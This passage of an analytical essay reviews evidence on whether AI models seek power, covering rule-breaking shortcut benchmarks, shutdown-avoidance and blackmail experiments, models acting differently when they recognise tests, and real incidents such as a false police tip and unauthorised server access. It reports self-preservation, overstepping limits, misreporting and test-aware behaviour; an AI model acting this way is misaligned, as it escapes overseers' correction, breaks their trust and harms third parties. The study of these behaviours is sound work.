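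Blocking the official route had the largest effect. When the route was open, the models completed 98.9 per cent of the tasks, so the shortcut added almost nothing to their chances of success. In causal influence diagram terms, the shortcut's value of control was close to zero. With the route blocked, the shortcut was the only way to succeed. The low rates of shortcut use in the other conditions may therefore partly reflect how little the models stood to gain.

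In one task, the models were still 500 credits short after trying every permitted measure. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also used language models to review the 86 cases, and found a shortcut that served the task in 83. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules before breaking them or using the shortcut. Some models then misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, said the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer. The researchers found no sign of coherent long-term planning against users, and they note that a false report doesn't prove deliberate deception.

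In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, the models used the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples when the official route was blocked. Each of three simple changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the policy, spelling out the specific rule, or letting them finish by reporting that they were stuck. The last change let an honest report count as success, so the models had less need to use the shortcut.

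Both benchmarks used short tasks. A model in *SysAdmin* had at most 25 turns for each task, and neither benchmark gave models days or weeks to benefit from early gains in control. These experiments therefore test the theorems on power-seeking where their predictions are weakest, because the theorems are strongest for agents that care about the distant future.

### Shutdown and blackmail

Other experiments have produced far higher rates. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs and went on to answer more problems.

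This fits the theory, since a model can't finish the problems once it has been shut down. But the researchers had also told the models to finish them, and gave no reason for the shutdown, so the models may have put one instruction ahead of another. When the researchers told them in the prompt to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but was still 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

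A follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. An agent that wanted to preserve itself should then have resisted more. The result suggests that confusion about instructions explains much of the original behaviour.

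In a better-known experiment, which Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 read in a fictional company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model tried to control another person's choice to protect its own future, as the instrumental argument predicts.

Imitation is another possible explanation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the developer now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. A model that imitates such stories might use blackmail even if staying on did nothing for its goals. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying whether survival helps with the model's task, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did with their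 shortcuts.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail in the original tests, and published case studies of models that acted against a user's instructions. In some cases, the models appeared to act to protect another model or to influence the result of an evaluation. These cases don't fit the pattern of a model that breaks a rule just to finish its work.

A prompt can also supply the desire for power directly. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated communities of language-model agents that worked in factories, shared resources and could attack one another. Power-seeking increased most in agents whose prompt said they valued "power and control over resources, people, and outcomes". GPT-5 counted the incidents, and a manual check of 30 samples found no errors. Even if the counts are accurate, they mainly show that agents follow a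 prompt to pursue power. They can't show whether agents with other goals would seek power as a means to those goals.

### When a model recognises a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, all of these rates could be too low. Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it recognises a test, and its measured rate of rule-breaking is 1 per cent. If it recognises half of the tests, it breaks the rules in 2 per cent of the others. If it recognises nine in ten, it breaks the rules in 10 per cent of the others.

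Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that the model recognised it was being tested and found 11 clear cases among 1,680. In ten of them, the model didn't use the shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in one transcript that it would "fail an alignment test" if it violated the policy. Azarm and colleagues tried to make their computer resemble a real one and also read the models' thoughts for signs that they recognised the test. Neither method can detect a model that recognises a test without saying so.

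The news site Upstox reported that Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested in both benchmarks, generally became more compliant when it suspected a test. This makes its perfect score in *Instrumental Choices* less reassuring, although Anthropic called the effect moderate and said it didn't prevent the company from learning about important problems.

The problem is worse in dramatic scenarios. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 that included a simulated murder attempt. The model's responses so often mentioned being in a test that Anthropic didn't publish the full results, because it doubted they represented behaviour in a real emergency. Models seem less likely to treat everyday office tasks as tests, which is a good reason to give more weight to the two recent benchmarks than to the blackmail experiment.

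### Actions on real websites and servers

Incidents outside a sandbox avoid some of these problems, though nobody designed them to answer a research question. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models during tests and internal work. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the most widely reported one, from 18 July. The company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Given a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model sent the police a false tip.

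Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

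The false tip was harmful, but it wasn't power-seeking in any sense that researchers have formalised. It gave the model no new means of control, and the model seems to have sent it because submitting the form was an example of a task for that page. Other incidents in the same disclosure come closer to power-seeking, because the models gained access that nobody had given them. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on data that the owners offered only for a fee. After the incidents, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would detect such behaviour.

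Anthropic had already disclosed in July that two more capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The task called for breaking into computers, so the models' actions don't show that they wanted control for any further purpose. But the people whose systems they entered still lost control, and the incident shows that models could take it when a safeguard failed.

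We can't estimate how often models act this way from these incidents, because nobody knows how many comparable opportunities the models passed up, and a company can only disclose the incidents it detects. Anthropic's assessments draw on wider evidence. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models the company had deployed by summer 2025 carried a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own. In a later risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic said it doesn't believe the model has dangerous, coherent goals, but has seen it take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.
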